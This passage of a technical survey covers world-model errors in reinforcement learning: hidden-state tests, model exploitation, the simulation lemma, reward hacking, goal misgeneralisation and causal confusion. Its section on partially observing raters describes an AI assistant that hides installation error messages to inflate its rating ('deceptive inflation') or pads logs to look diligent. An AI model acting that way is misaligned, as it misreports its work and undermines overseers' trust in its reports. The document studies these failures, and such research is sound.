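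In a T-shaped maze, for example, the first square is blue or red, and its colour indicates which way to turn at a junction that always looks the same. Suppose blue means "up", a correct turn earns 1 and a wrong turn earns 0, and the agent goes up two-thirds of the time whatever the colour. The Monte Carlo estimate for the blue square is the average return after blue, which is 2/3. The one-step estimate instead uses the value of the junction, which is 1/2 because it averages the blue and red cases. The gap of 1/6 shows that the junction has hidden state.

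If the agent turned up exactly half the time, both estimates would be 1/2 and the gap would be zero. The paper proves that if any policy reveals a discrepancy, almost all policies do, so policies that hide it are exceptions. When observations are full states, the discrepancy is always zero.

In a few environments with hidden state, the difference between the two value estimates is zero for every policy. In one example, the agent sees two colours in turn, and the right action depends on whether they match. Neither colour alone predicts the reward, so both estimates are zero everywhere. Giving the agent one bit of memory, with random rules for updating it, was almost always enough to reveal the hidden state.

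The discrepancy can also help in training. The researchers trained agents with memory on four hard tasks, including a version of Pac-Man with short-range sensors, and penalised any gap between the two estimates. These agents beat similar agents trained without the penalty on all four tasks. On one task, the agents without the penalty learned to leave immediately for a reward of 10 and never improved.

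This is a good test for missing memory, but it works only when the hidden state affects rewards in the data and leaves some trace in the agent's history. The discrepancy would be zero in records from light rain alone, and tiny if storms covered two encounters.

### Human raters who see part of what happened

Many language models learn from human feedback instead of a fixed reward. Human raters compare examples of a model's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score well on the reward model. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the raters see only part of the behaviour.

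In the paper's main example, an AI assistant installs software and can suppress error messages in the log that the user sees. Suppose that a failed installation is worth −5, a failed installation with a hidden error is worth −6, and not trying is worth 0. When the log shows no message, the user thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant didn't try and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, so the user values the outcome at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. Hiding the error therefore raises the apparent score from −5 to −0.6 while lowering the true score from −5 to −6.

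Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation". They also describe "overjustification", in which the assistant makes the real outcome worse in order to look good. For example, it might fill the log with details the user doesn't want so that the user won't doubt it did the work. They prove that if what happened fully determines the log, a policy that is best by the raters' judgments but not truly optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This holds in comparison with any truly optimal policy that the raters would not also rank as best.

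The standard method of learning a reward from human comparisons assumes that raters see everything, so its model of the raters is misspecified when they don't. Correcting that model may still leave the reward underspecified. If a successful installation produces the same log with or without suppressed errors, the raters' choices reveal only an average of the values of the two outcomes, and further comparisons won't separate them.

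Lang and colleagues tested this in four small settings with a simulated rater. The standard method never found the optimal policy. A method that was told what the rater could see and believed found it in three of the four settings, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck because the feedback had not fully determined the reward. The method would be harder to apply to real raters, since nobody knows exactly what they believe about the parts they can't see.

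### Seeds and stress tests

The most promising checks make one of the premises false. A developer can train several copies of a model with different random seeds and compare them, as D'Amour and colleagues did with image classifiers. But this will reveal the gap in the car's experience only if the developer checks each copy's predictions for heavy rain. Even then, the comparison will miss the gap if the software starts every unknown risk at zero, because all the copies will predict zero.

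Stress tests change the situations that the agent meets, and the results depend heavily on who picks them. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 small language models on chess games written as lists of moves. They then had an opponent play only legal moves and counted the games in which the model replied with an illegal one. None of the 24 models was free of illegal moves. One of them, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in:

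- 17% of games when the opponent played the moves the model itself thought likeliest
- 67% when the opponent played at random
- 97% when the opponent chose moves to provoke an illegal reply

A developer who ran only the easiest of these tests would have badly underestimated the problem, and it isn't always obvious which test is easiest. For a model trained on 16 million human games, random moves produced fewer failures (11%) than the moves the model ranked highest (29%).

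### Testing for an implicit map

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model has implicitly learned an accurate map of its world. They trained language models on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as turns such as "north" and "east". The models did very well on the usual check. The next turn they rated most likely was legal nearly 100% of the time.

Two further tests gave different results. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination. The distinction test checks whether the network separates routes that end in different places. A perfect map scores 1 on each.

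| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest paths with noise | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

A network trained on shortest paths gave valid routes 99% of the time when nothing interfered, but only 69% of the time when random legal turns replaced 1% of its choices. A network trained on random walks still gave valid routes 74% of the time when such turns replaced three-quarters of its choices, because its training data covered more of the places that detours lead to.

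Longer training helped but didn't remove the differences. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained four networks with different training objectives on the random walks, making six passes through the data instead of one. All four scored 100% on legal next turns, so a developer could not have used this usual check to choose between them. Their scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.71 on compression, and from 85% to 95% with detours at three-quarters of the turns.

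Vafa and colleagues took the low compression scores and a reconstructed map full of impossible streets as evidence that even the random-walk network lacked a coherent map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found one inside that network (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026). They could identify the taxi's position from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the activity to represent a different intersection, the network usually chose the right move for the new position, so it was using the map.

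The network failed to keep track of its place on unfamiliar routes. The shortest possible route for a test journey was typically 32 moves, while training journeys began about 9 moves from their destination. States late in a journey but still far from the goal made up 0.1% of training and 5.4% of the test. Strengthening the network's internal signal for its true position raised its compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. The networks trained on shortest paths, by contrast, did lack a good map. The same method could reliably identify only 13% to 17% of intersections.

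A poor score on these tests reveals a problem that next-turn accuracy misses, but it doesn't identify the cause. Looking inside the network can help find it, though reading a position from the network's activity is not enough. Balogh and Jelasity found that in most of their chess models, the board positions they could read out had no causal role in the next move.

Another option is to give the network a new task that depends on the same facts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict planets' orbits, then trained it further on a few examples of the forces acting on the planets. A network that had learned Newton's laws should have learned to predict the forces easily. Instead, this network's predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the data set, so it had learned to predict orbits accurately without learning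 the right law.

Developers also can't determine the cause of failures after release by observation alone. In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask how much of an agent's lost reward comes from its world model and how much from the rule it uses to choose actions. They construct a family of environments in which the agent's experience is identical, but the rule's share of the loss ranges from none to all. The model may even be exactly right about everything the agent has tried. Developers can tell which part needs fixing only if the agent tries other actions.

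## How optimisation finds and uses the errors in a model

Optimisation is a harder test of a model than its training checks. An optimiser is any procedure that searches for the action or policy with the highest predicted return by comparing many candidates in the model. A candidate can be chosen because it is good or because the model overestimates its return, so the chosen candidate's predicted return tends to be too high even when the model is right on average. When the chosen policy does well in the model but badly in the real environment because of the model's errors, researchers call this *model exploitation*, although it requires no intent to exploit the errors.

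Suppose a car keeps a separate record for each of 20 roads that flood after heavy rain. The true risk of deep water is 2% on every road, and the car has 50 recorded crossings of each. The chance that 50 crossings include no deep water is 36%, so about seven of the 20 roads will look safe. If the car picks the road with the best record, it will choose one of those seven, predict a reward of 1, and receive 1 − 101 × 0.02 = −1.02 on average. If it picked a road at random, its prediction would be right on average. The chance of making this mistake is 36% when the car has only one road to consider, and almost 100% when it has 20.

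### Lucky errors and shared errors

Statisticians usually call this the winner's curse, and *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) lists other names for it, including the optimizer's curse. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) calls it "planner overfitting" when an agent's behaviour fits the errors in its model.

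In the example of the 20 roads, the errors come from luck, so fresh data will expose them. Another 50 crossings of the chosen road would include one deep crossing on average. Analysts therefore often use half of their data to choose a policy and evaluate it with a second model fitted to the other half.

Splitting the data doesn't help if both models have the same error. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, prove this with an example. A decision-maker picks a treatment level $t$ between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line to 100 at $t = 0.99$, then drops to 0 at $t = 1$. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data from randomly chosen treatments and gets $99.5t$, which explains about 96% of the variation in outcomes. But the optimiser picks $t = 1$, where the line predicts 99.5 and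 the true outcome is 0. A second model fitted to new data would be the same line, so it would also predict 99.5 at $t = 1$.

In a misspecified model, exploitation arises because every version the learner could get from those data has the error, and optimisation leads the policy to where the error is largest. In an underspecified model, exploitation depends on which of the several versions that fit the data the learner happened to get. For the car trained only in light rain, model A overstates the value of crossing after heavy rain and model B doesn't, so a policy chosen with model A scores well in model A but badly in model B.

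Evaluating a policy in a second copy of the model can therefore expose a lucky error, but not one that the copies share. Bastani and colleagues show that regularisation, a standard technique that pulls estimates towards a default value such as zero, can give the copies the same error even when the model class contains the true model. The pull is strongest where data are scarce, as with the car whose software starts every unknown risk at zero.

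The effect can be large. Bastani and colleagues simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could raise employment above the level under random assignment. They still estimated gains of around 60% when they used the standard evaluation method, which relies on a model to predict how refugees would have fared in other cities. Published studies of real refugees had used the same kind of method to estimate gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't show that the real gains were zero, and one of the teams behind those studies has since confirmed gains with a method that doesn't rely on such a model.

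### The simulation lemma

So far the agent has made one choice. When it plans many steps ahead, an early prediction error puts it in the wrong imagined state, and its next prediction starts from there. The *simulation lemma* bounds the resulting error in a policy's estimated value. Kearns and Singh introduced the lemma in work on exploration, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives its constants.

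Take a real environment and a model with the same states and actions, and rewards between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest error in the model's expected reward for any state. Let $\epsilon_T$ be the largest error in its next-state probabilities for any state, adding up the differences over all next states. If the model moves 1% of the probability from one state to another, it is 1% too low in one place and 1% too high in the other, so $\epsilon_T = 0.02$. For any policy $\pi$ and starting state $s$, the lemma says that

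$$\left|V^\pi(s) - \hat{V}^\pi(s)\right| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $V^\pi$ is the policy's true value and $\hat{V}^\pi$ its value in the model. The squared term makes the bound grow quickly with the *effective horizon*, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about.

Lobel and Parr prove that this bound is far too loose for long horizons. It effectively counts another 1% of probability as misplaced at every step, which soon comes to more than 100%. They instead track how much the real and imagined distributions over states still overlap. After $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$, which shrinks towards zero but never goes below it. Written as a single fraction, the resulting bound is

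$$\left|V^\pi(s) - \hat{V}^\pi(s)\right| \le \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_R + \gamma\,\epsilon_T/2}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma+\gamma\,\epsilon_T/2)}.$$

With perfect rewards and 1% of the probability misplaced, the two bounds are:

| Discount $\gamma$ | Effective horizon, and highest possible value | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

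In the last row, the original bound is ten times the highest value any policy could have, so it is uninformative. Even under the tight bound, when the horizon grows from 10 to 100, the possible error grows about sixtyfold in absolute terms, and rises from 8% to half of the highest possible value.

A two-state example reaches the tight bound. In one environment, the agent collects a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the other, it has a 1% chance at each step of falling into a state where it earns nothing from then on. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expected discounted returns are 100 and 50.3.

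The lemma compares the value of the same policy in two environments. An agent that picks the best policy in its model can lose up to twice the lemma's bound, because the model may overestimate the value of the policy the agent picks and underestimate the value of the policy that is best in the real environment.

The lemma also requires a limit on the error in *every* state, which an average doesn't provide. In the first region, the rain-blind car's model misplaces 0.1% of the probability after light rain and 1.9% after heavy rain. The average over the car's encounters is 0.19%, but the lemma requires the 1.9% figure, which is ten times larger.

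### Compounding errors in imagined trajectories

The lemma gives an upper bound, and real errors may stay well below it. But Talvitie found that even a narrow fault can spread. In one version of the spaceship game described earlier, the centre of each target moves from side to side. A model given only the latest image can't determine which way a centre is moving, though it can predict every other pixel correctly. When the model simulated games, its errors compounded until the predictions were useless, and a planner that relied on them failed badly. The model class was misspecified because it had no way to store the direction of movement. The same planner did much better with a model trained to predict from its own flawed images.

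Planning further ahead can therefore make an agent perform worse. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the planning horizon on four control tasks without changing the trained models. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, the return on three of the four was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the usual setting. Some of this drop may be due to the planner, which had to search for longer plans with the same number of samples. *POMRL* (2022) found that the best horizon gets longer as the agent collects more samples of each action in each state, which suggests that scarce data is often part of the problem.

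### Reversed rankings

An agent doesn't need correct values to choose well. If a model overstated every policy's value by 50, the agent would still pick the right one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines exploitation by how models rank policies. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under transition model $T$. Two transition models $T$ and $T'$ are *exploitable*, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

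$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

The rain-blind car is a small example. After it moves to the wetter region, its model still gives 0.899 per encounter for always driving through and 0 for always rerouting. The true figures are −0.01 and 0. The model and the environment rank the two policies in opposite orders, so this pair of model and environment is exploitable.

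The paper's main theorem shows that this is almost unavoidable when the agent has many policies to choose from. A model is *trivial* if it gives every policy the same value, and two models are *equivalent* if they rank all the policies in the same order. A set of policies is *open* if slightly changing any policy's action probabilities, in any direction, gives another policy in the set. If the set of available policies contains an open set, then any two models that are neither trivial nor equivalent are exploitable.

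The proof considers how small changes to a policy affect its value. In each model, some direction of change raises the value fastest. If these directions differ between the two models, some small change raises the value in one model and lowers it in the other. Taking a small step in that direction and another in the opposite direction gives two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. Otherwise, the two directions agree at every policy in the open set. Because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, the directions must then agree at every policy, so the models are equivalent.

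The theorem also applies to the set of policies within any fixed distance of the best return, and to the set of nearly deterministic policies, so the reversals are not limited to bad policies that no training method would produce.

The reversed ranking that the theorem guarantees may do little harm. If we restrict the set to policies within 0.01 of the best return, the theorem still guarantees a reversal, but choosing the wrong policy lowers the return by at most 0.01. The theorem doesn't establish how large a reversal is, whether it affects the policy that the model ranks highest, or whether any learning algorithm would ever compare the two policies. The rain-blind car picks the worse of its two policies, but this lowers its return by only 0.01 per encounter.

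### Finite sets of policies and reward hacking

The definition follows one that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022 for *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well on the reward its designers wrote down but badly on the one they intended. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Like exploitation, hacking is nearly inevitable on large sets of policies, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives both results from the same theorem about values.

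The two problems differ when there are finitely many policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any finite set of policies and any reward function, there is another reward function that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the first and never reverses its ranking of two policies. (The newer paper adds a condition missing from their statement.) Designers can therefore safely simplify a reward in at least one way. The newer paper shows with a counterexample that there is no such guarantee for transition models.

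The counterexample has two states, and in each state one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. Of the three policies, the first takes the rewarded action in both states, the second in one, and the third in neither. The first always earns the most and the third always earns nothing, however the actions move the agent between states. The policies therefore have the same ranking under every transition model, so all transition models are equivalent.

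Exploitation is impossible in the counterexample, which shows only that one can't always find a model that ranks policies differently and is still safe. It therefore doesn't support the sentence that introduces it in the paper, which says that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets". A developer who chooses among a few finished policies may be in a good position, because the simulation lemma implies that a model can't reverse the ranking of two policies whose true values differ by more than twice the lemma's bound.

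The paper also proves that for any exploitable pair of models there is a hackable pair of rewards. The converse is false, because when neither the rewards nor the policies depend on the state, two rewards can still rank the policies in opposite orders, but changing the transition model doesn't change any policy's return. The first result is weaker than it seems. To build the second reward function, the proof uses how often each policy visits each state and action under the first model, but it never uses the second model. The same construction would work for any two policies with different returns.

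### The safe horizon

Since tiny reversals do little harm, the paper also defines a weaker condition. Two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they rank two policies in opposite orders and each model puts the gap at more than $\varepsilon$. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of next-state probability that the models place differently for any state and action. The paper proves that the models are not $\varepsilon$-exploitable, on any set of policies, if the effective horizon is no longer than

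$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

To prove this, suppose policy A is better than policy B by more than $\varepsilon$ under one model, and worse by more than $\varepsilon$ under the other. The two models' values must then differ by a total of more than $2\varepsilon$ across the two policies, so they differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on at least one. The tight simulation lemma rules this out for horizons up to $H$, where its bound reaches $\varepsilon$.

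For example, if $\delta$ is 1% and the designers will tolerate a reversal worth one step's maximum reward ($\varepsilon = 1$), the safe horizon is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate raises the safe horizon to only 101 steps.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, an agent that sees the full state, and rewards that are the same in both models and lie between 0 and 1. Other rewards have to be rescaled, which matters a lot when disasters carry large penalties. The flooded-road rewards run from −100 to 1, so $\varepsilon = 1$ would allow a reversal of 101 points, more than the penalty for driving into deep water. To keep reversals below 1 point, the designers would need $\varepsilon = 1/101$, and the safe horizon would fall from 11 steps to 1.6.

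It is also a worst-case guarantee, so a longer horizon isn't necessarily unsafe. In four examples from the paper, each with three states and $\gamma = 0.9$, the theorem could rule out only reversals larger than 5.6 to 8.8, depending on the example. The largest actual reversals along the family of policies the paper examined were 0, 0, 0.66 and 4.35. One of the models with no reversals misplaced up to 14% of the probability.

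The theorem doesn't cover agents with hidden state, which the paper leaves to future work. A developer usually can't calculate $\delta$, because that requires the true transition probabilities, including those for actions nobody has tried.

### Exploitation in learned models

*Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee et al., 2026) measured how far learned models overstate results. DIAMOND, a world model that generates video-game images, predicted the score of its own policy at Pong. Over 48 games, it overestimated the score by an average of 0.6 points after 100 steps and 23.9 after 2,000, and never underestimated it. Errors unrelated to the choice of policy could have raised or lowered the predicted score. A second model, LeWM, planned how a robot arm should move a cube. The plans failed in 23 of 30 tasks, and the model had predicted success in 21 of those 23.

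Li and colleagues then looked for the steps responsible by replacing parts of an imagined game with real transitions and checking whether the predicted outcome changed. In 14 Pong games where the model got the score wrong within 100 steps, correcting the score took 2.7 replaced steps on average. In one of these games, the model predicted that the ball would pass the opponent at step 66. Correcting any single step from 61 to 66 removed the false point. The largest image error came at step 70, where the model placed a paddle a few pixels off, but correcting it did not change the predicted outcome. The cube model was harder to repair, and in 27 of 45 failures the researchers had to replace at least five of the ten blocks of steps in its plan.

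Prediction error can therefore be a poor way to choose a model for planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained versions of a world model, and the worst at predicting the next step was by far the best for long plans. The versions differed in how much history they received, so accuracy may not explain the result. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two robot world models overestimated success, most of all for the weakest policies, which made good and bad policies look more alike. It suggests that such models learn mainly from successful demonstrations and still overestimate success when a policy departs from them.

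*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) provides the clearest case of exploitation during training. Kieto trained a policy inside a learned model of a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's towers, then tested it in the real game against the game's built-in opponent. In two early runs, the policy repeatedly climbed to about 30 wins in 60 games, then fell to between zero and eight within a few updates.

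Nothing Kieto measured inside the model tracked the collapse. For instance, reward in imagined games had a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins. In the real game, kills and deaths fell along with wins because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The model gave too much reward for safe play, and a penalty for dying made avoiding fights look even better.

The model predicted the right number of fallen towers on its training data, but 1.79 times the true number on the policy's own games. Retraining on such games reduced this ratio to 1.16. To test how much this mattered, Kieto took a policy that won 53% of its games and trained it further in each model, with everything else the same. Its win rate fell to 49% with the old model and rose to 58% with the retrained one. A longer process, which kept collecting real games and penalised the policy for moving away from its best earlier version,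 reached 70%. These win rates are all for the side of the map that always wins when the opponent plays itself, and the policy won no games from the other side.

Much of the original fault looks like underspecification by the diagnostic questions given earlier, because new data helped without a change of model class. But even after training on thousands of the policy's games, the model still produced only 17% as many stuns (attacks that briefly disable a hero) as the real game, and almost never at the right moment. Kieto's experiments don't show whether this was due to misspecification or to training that gave too little weight to rare events.

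Optimisation doesn't always exploit a model's errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns when an agent learned to swing up a two-link pendulum. It attributes this to a short planning horizon and to replanning at every step.

### RENEW

Most defences penalise an agent for going where its model is uncertain. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) instead try to correct the model by asking people which of two imagined events is more realistic. In one of their examples, a model of a maze lets the agent pass through a wall and reach the goal in 3 steps instead of 7. A person asked which attempt is more successful might choose the one that goes through the wall, and so reinforce the error, but would reject that attempt if asked which is more realistic.

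The method adjusts the model so that it gives higher probability to the events people prefer. If $\ell(\sigma)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a sequence of events $\sigma$, the chance that a person prefers $\sigma^0$ to $\sigma^1$ is taken to be

$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0) - \ell(\sigma^1))}}.$$

Each comparison carries little information. When events were chosen at random, it took about a million comparisons to match what a model learned from 1,000 ordinary observations. RENEW gets more from each comparison by training three copies of the model and selecting mainly situations in which the copies disagree. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons selected this way raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% for random comparisons. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, RENEW improved the model,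 while random comparisons made it worse.

These results are promising, but they don't yet show that RENEW prevents exploitation. A program with access to the true rules answered all the questions, so the method has not been tested on human mistakes. The environments were also small. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the model's prediction errors and uncertainty, but not the return of a policy optimised in the repaired model. An optimiser might still find the 2.8% of predictions that were wrong.

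RENEW is better suited to underspecified models because it looks for disagreement between copies of a model. Copies of the rain-blind model would all agree, so RENEW would be unlikely to request feedback about floods. Even if it did, a safe crossing and a plunge into deep water are both realistic, so a person couldn't reject either one the way they could reject a car driving through a wall. The model's error is in how often each one happens, which is hard to judge from a pair of examples.

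## Experiments on trained agents whose environment changes

An error that is harmless during training can cause an agent to fail when the environment changes. Researchers study this by training agents in one version of a game or task and testing them in another. An agent may lose its skill in the new environment, or it may keep its skill but pursue the wrong goal. Its designers may also have rewarded the wrong thing from the start, so that the agent does what training taught it.

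*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent keeps its skills after its environment changes but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish it from a badly chosen reward by how well the agent scores on its training reward after the change. An agent with a badly chosen reward still scores well, while one with goal misgeneralisation scores badly. Both problems can occur at once, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out.

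Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from a lost skill by comparing whether the agent's path is better explained by its heading for some goal or by its following a rule with no goal. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's former location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 7% for an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation needs a probability for every goal the agent might have, so it quickly becomes impractical as environments grow.

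A wrong goal is an error in the agent's world model if that model covers which outcomes bring reward. An agent can model the environment's dynamics well and still be wrong about reward.

### The coin and the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids obstacles and monsters, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random place. The agent still crossed the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

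A success rate alone can hide an agent's failure to pursue the coin. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the misplaced coin in 59.1% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The trained agent collected coins that lay in its path and ran past the others, so the small difference may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The training data fit two readings of the reward, "the coin earns 10" and "the end of the level earns 10", because both predict the same rewards in every training level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, which shows that the agent's network could represent the right reading. The improvement came from a new kind of data with the same model class, so the fault is underspecification. Langosco and colleagues make the same diagnosis.

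The agent's "actor", which chooses actions, and its "critic", which estimates how much reward will follow, learned different wrong goals. The actor learned to go right, whereas the critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to those values. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials that reached the wall, although the critic assigned high value to staying there.

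In a maze game, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This wasn't obviously a mistake, because the training reward didn't specify whether colour or shape mattered.

A third game, Keys and Chests, is harder to classify. The agent earns a reward for opening a chest, which uses up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Picking up a key earned nothing in training, so the training rewards ruled out the hypothesis that keys earn reward. But collecting every key was a good policy in training because keys were scarce. Training therefore determined the reward more fully than it determined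 the policy.

### How many exceptions does training need?

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also reproduced the CoinRun result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The coin's position only had to vary enough during training to separate the coin from the end of the level.

Some tasks need more. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few exceptions may not suffice. Suppose a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze, and returns lie between 0 and 1. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training mazes in which going to the corner isn't optimal. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training reliably gets only within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, and

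$$\alpha \le \varepsilon,$$

then training can end with the corner-seeking policy. The theorem shows that this is possible, without saying how likely it is.

In the experiments, agents trained in the ordinary way on randomly generated mazes could learn the wrong goal because few or none of the mazes distinguished it from the right one. Goal misgeneralisation persisted until such mazes made up about 10% of training in two of the three games, and 1% in the third. Even a smaller share favours the right goal, but the agent gains very little reward by learning it.

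Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is an adversary that picks the mazes where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return, is largest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. In theory, a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under any mixture of these mazes. This is because a policy that sees the whole maze can reach zero regret in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero, and average regret can't exceed worst-case regret.

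The more sophisticated practical methods came closer to this. The best one, which was given the highest possible return in each maze, worked at every positive share of exceptions tested, down to one maze in 100,000. Without that information, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests because its estimates of regret were biased. If there were no exceptions, it could find them only if it could also create them. Similarly, an adversary can't help the car trained only in light rain if the simulator can't produce heavy rain.

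The same networks learned the right goal when they saw enough exceptions, so their ability to represent it was not the obstacle.

### Which reading an agent picks

When the evidence fits several goals, something else must determine which one an agent pursues. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with 108 agents. Twelve were trained to reach one kind of object in a maze, such as a red cross, and 96 were then trained on a second kind. Brown and Young offered each agent all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, in 100 mazes per pair.

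A single score for each object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in 89.7% of held-out pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of the yellow gem result, so whether agents favour shape or colour probably depends on details of the images or the network.

An agent's preferences also depended on its earlier training. An agent that had learned to value a feature in the first stage still valued it after the second, even if the second goal lacked that feature. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued it more and learned less about any new features. Swapping the order of the stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably.

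This experiment was designed so that the reward fit several goals. With one object in the maze, "reach red things", "reach crosses" and "reach any object" all earn the same reward. The agents could represent the differences between these goals, since they acted on those differences when given a choice.

### Causal confusion

In imitation learning, the agent gets no rewards and learns from recordings of an expert to predict what the expert would do. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that giving such an agent more information can make it act worse.

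"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" gives the example of a car that learns to brake from a camera whose view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The car can learn to brake when it sees the light instead of when it sees a pedestrian. Suppose the human driver brakes once in 1,000 frames and holds the brake for 50 of them. A policy that copies the light is wrong only in the frame where braking starts and the frame where it ends, so it agrees with the driver 99.8% of the time. When the policy drives the car itself, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after braking starts.

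De Haan and colleagues reproduced this in five standard control tasks and video games by adding the expert's previous action to what the agent could see. In Pong, the agent with this extra information predicted the expert's held-out actions better but played worse. They also cite an earlier study of driving in Grand Theft Auto V. A network that saw the car's recent path predicted the expert's driving better than one that didn't, but it covered 46% less distance and averaged 6.5 collisions rather than 3.4, with wide variation.

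Giving the imitator a record of the past did harm here, even though hidden state should make memory useful. The record contained the expert's own decisions, and because the expert's last action predicts its next one very well, an imitator can learn to copy the previous action. When the imitator drives, that previous action is its own, so copying it only repeats its mistakes.

Some imitators were clearly underspecified. In *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to pick up a cup by imitating demonstrations. The cup is always in the same position relative to a bowl, so rules such as "reach for the cup" and "reach to the left of the bowl" give identical actions in every demonstration, but different actions once somebody moves the bowl.

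The driving result is different because the two policies didn't tie on the recordings; the one with history scored better. A network that sees the history can ignore it, so its model class contained the better driver, but the training score favored the worse one. This is a mismatch between training and use, like the classifier that looks for grass to find cows. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes an extreme case where copying an input is the exact solution to the imitation problem and no amount of data removes the shortcut.

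*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. The car can learn the right rule if the camera can see the hazard. If only the human driver could see it, no policy based on the camera can copy the driver for the right reason, and the light may be the best clue available. The driving experiment's scores can't be used to measure how much of the gap, if any, came from this hidden common cause.

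De Haan and colleagues' repair gives better evidence about their tasks. They trained one network to act under every possible choice of which inputs to ignore, then tried some of these choices in the environment and kept the ones that earned the most reward. In two simple control tasks, this method recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes and correctly ignored the previous action. The model class already contained a good policy, and acting in the environment provided the new kind of data needed to identify it. On some tasks, more demonstrations like the original ones also helped, so part of the problem there was too little data.

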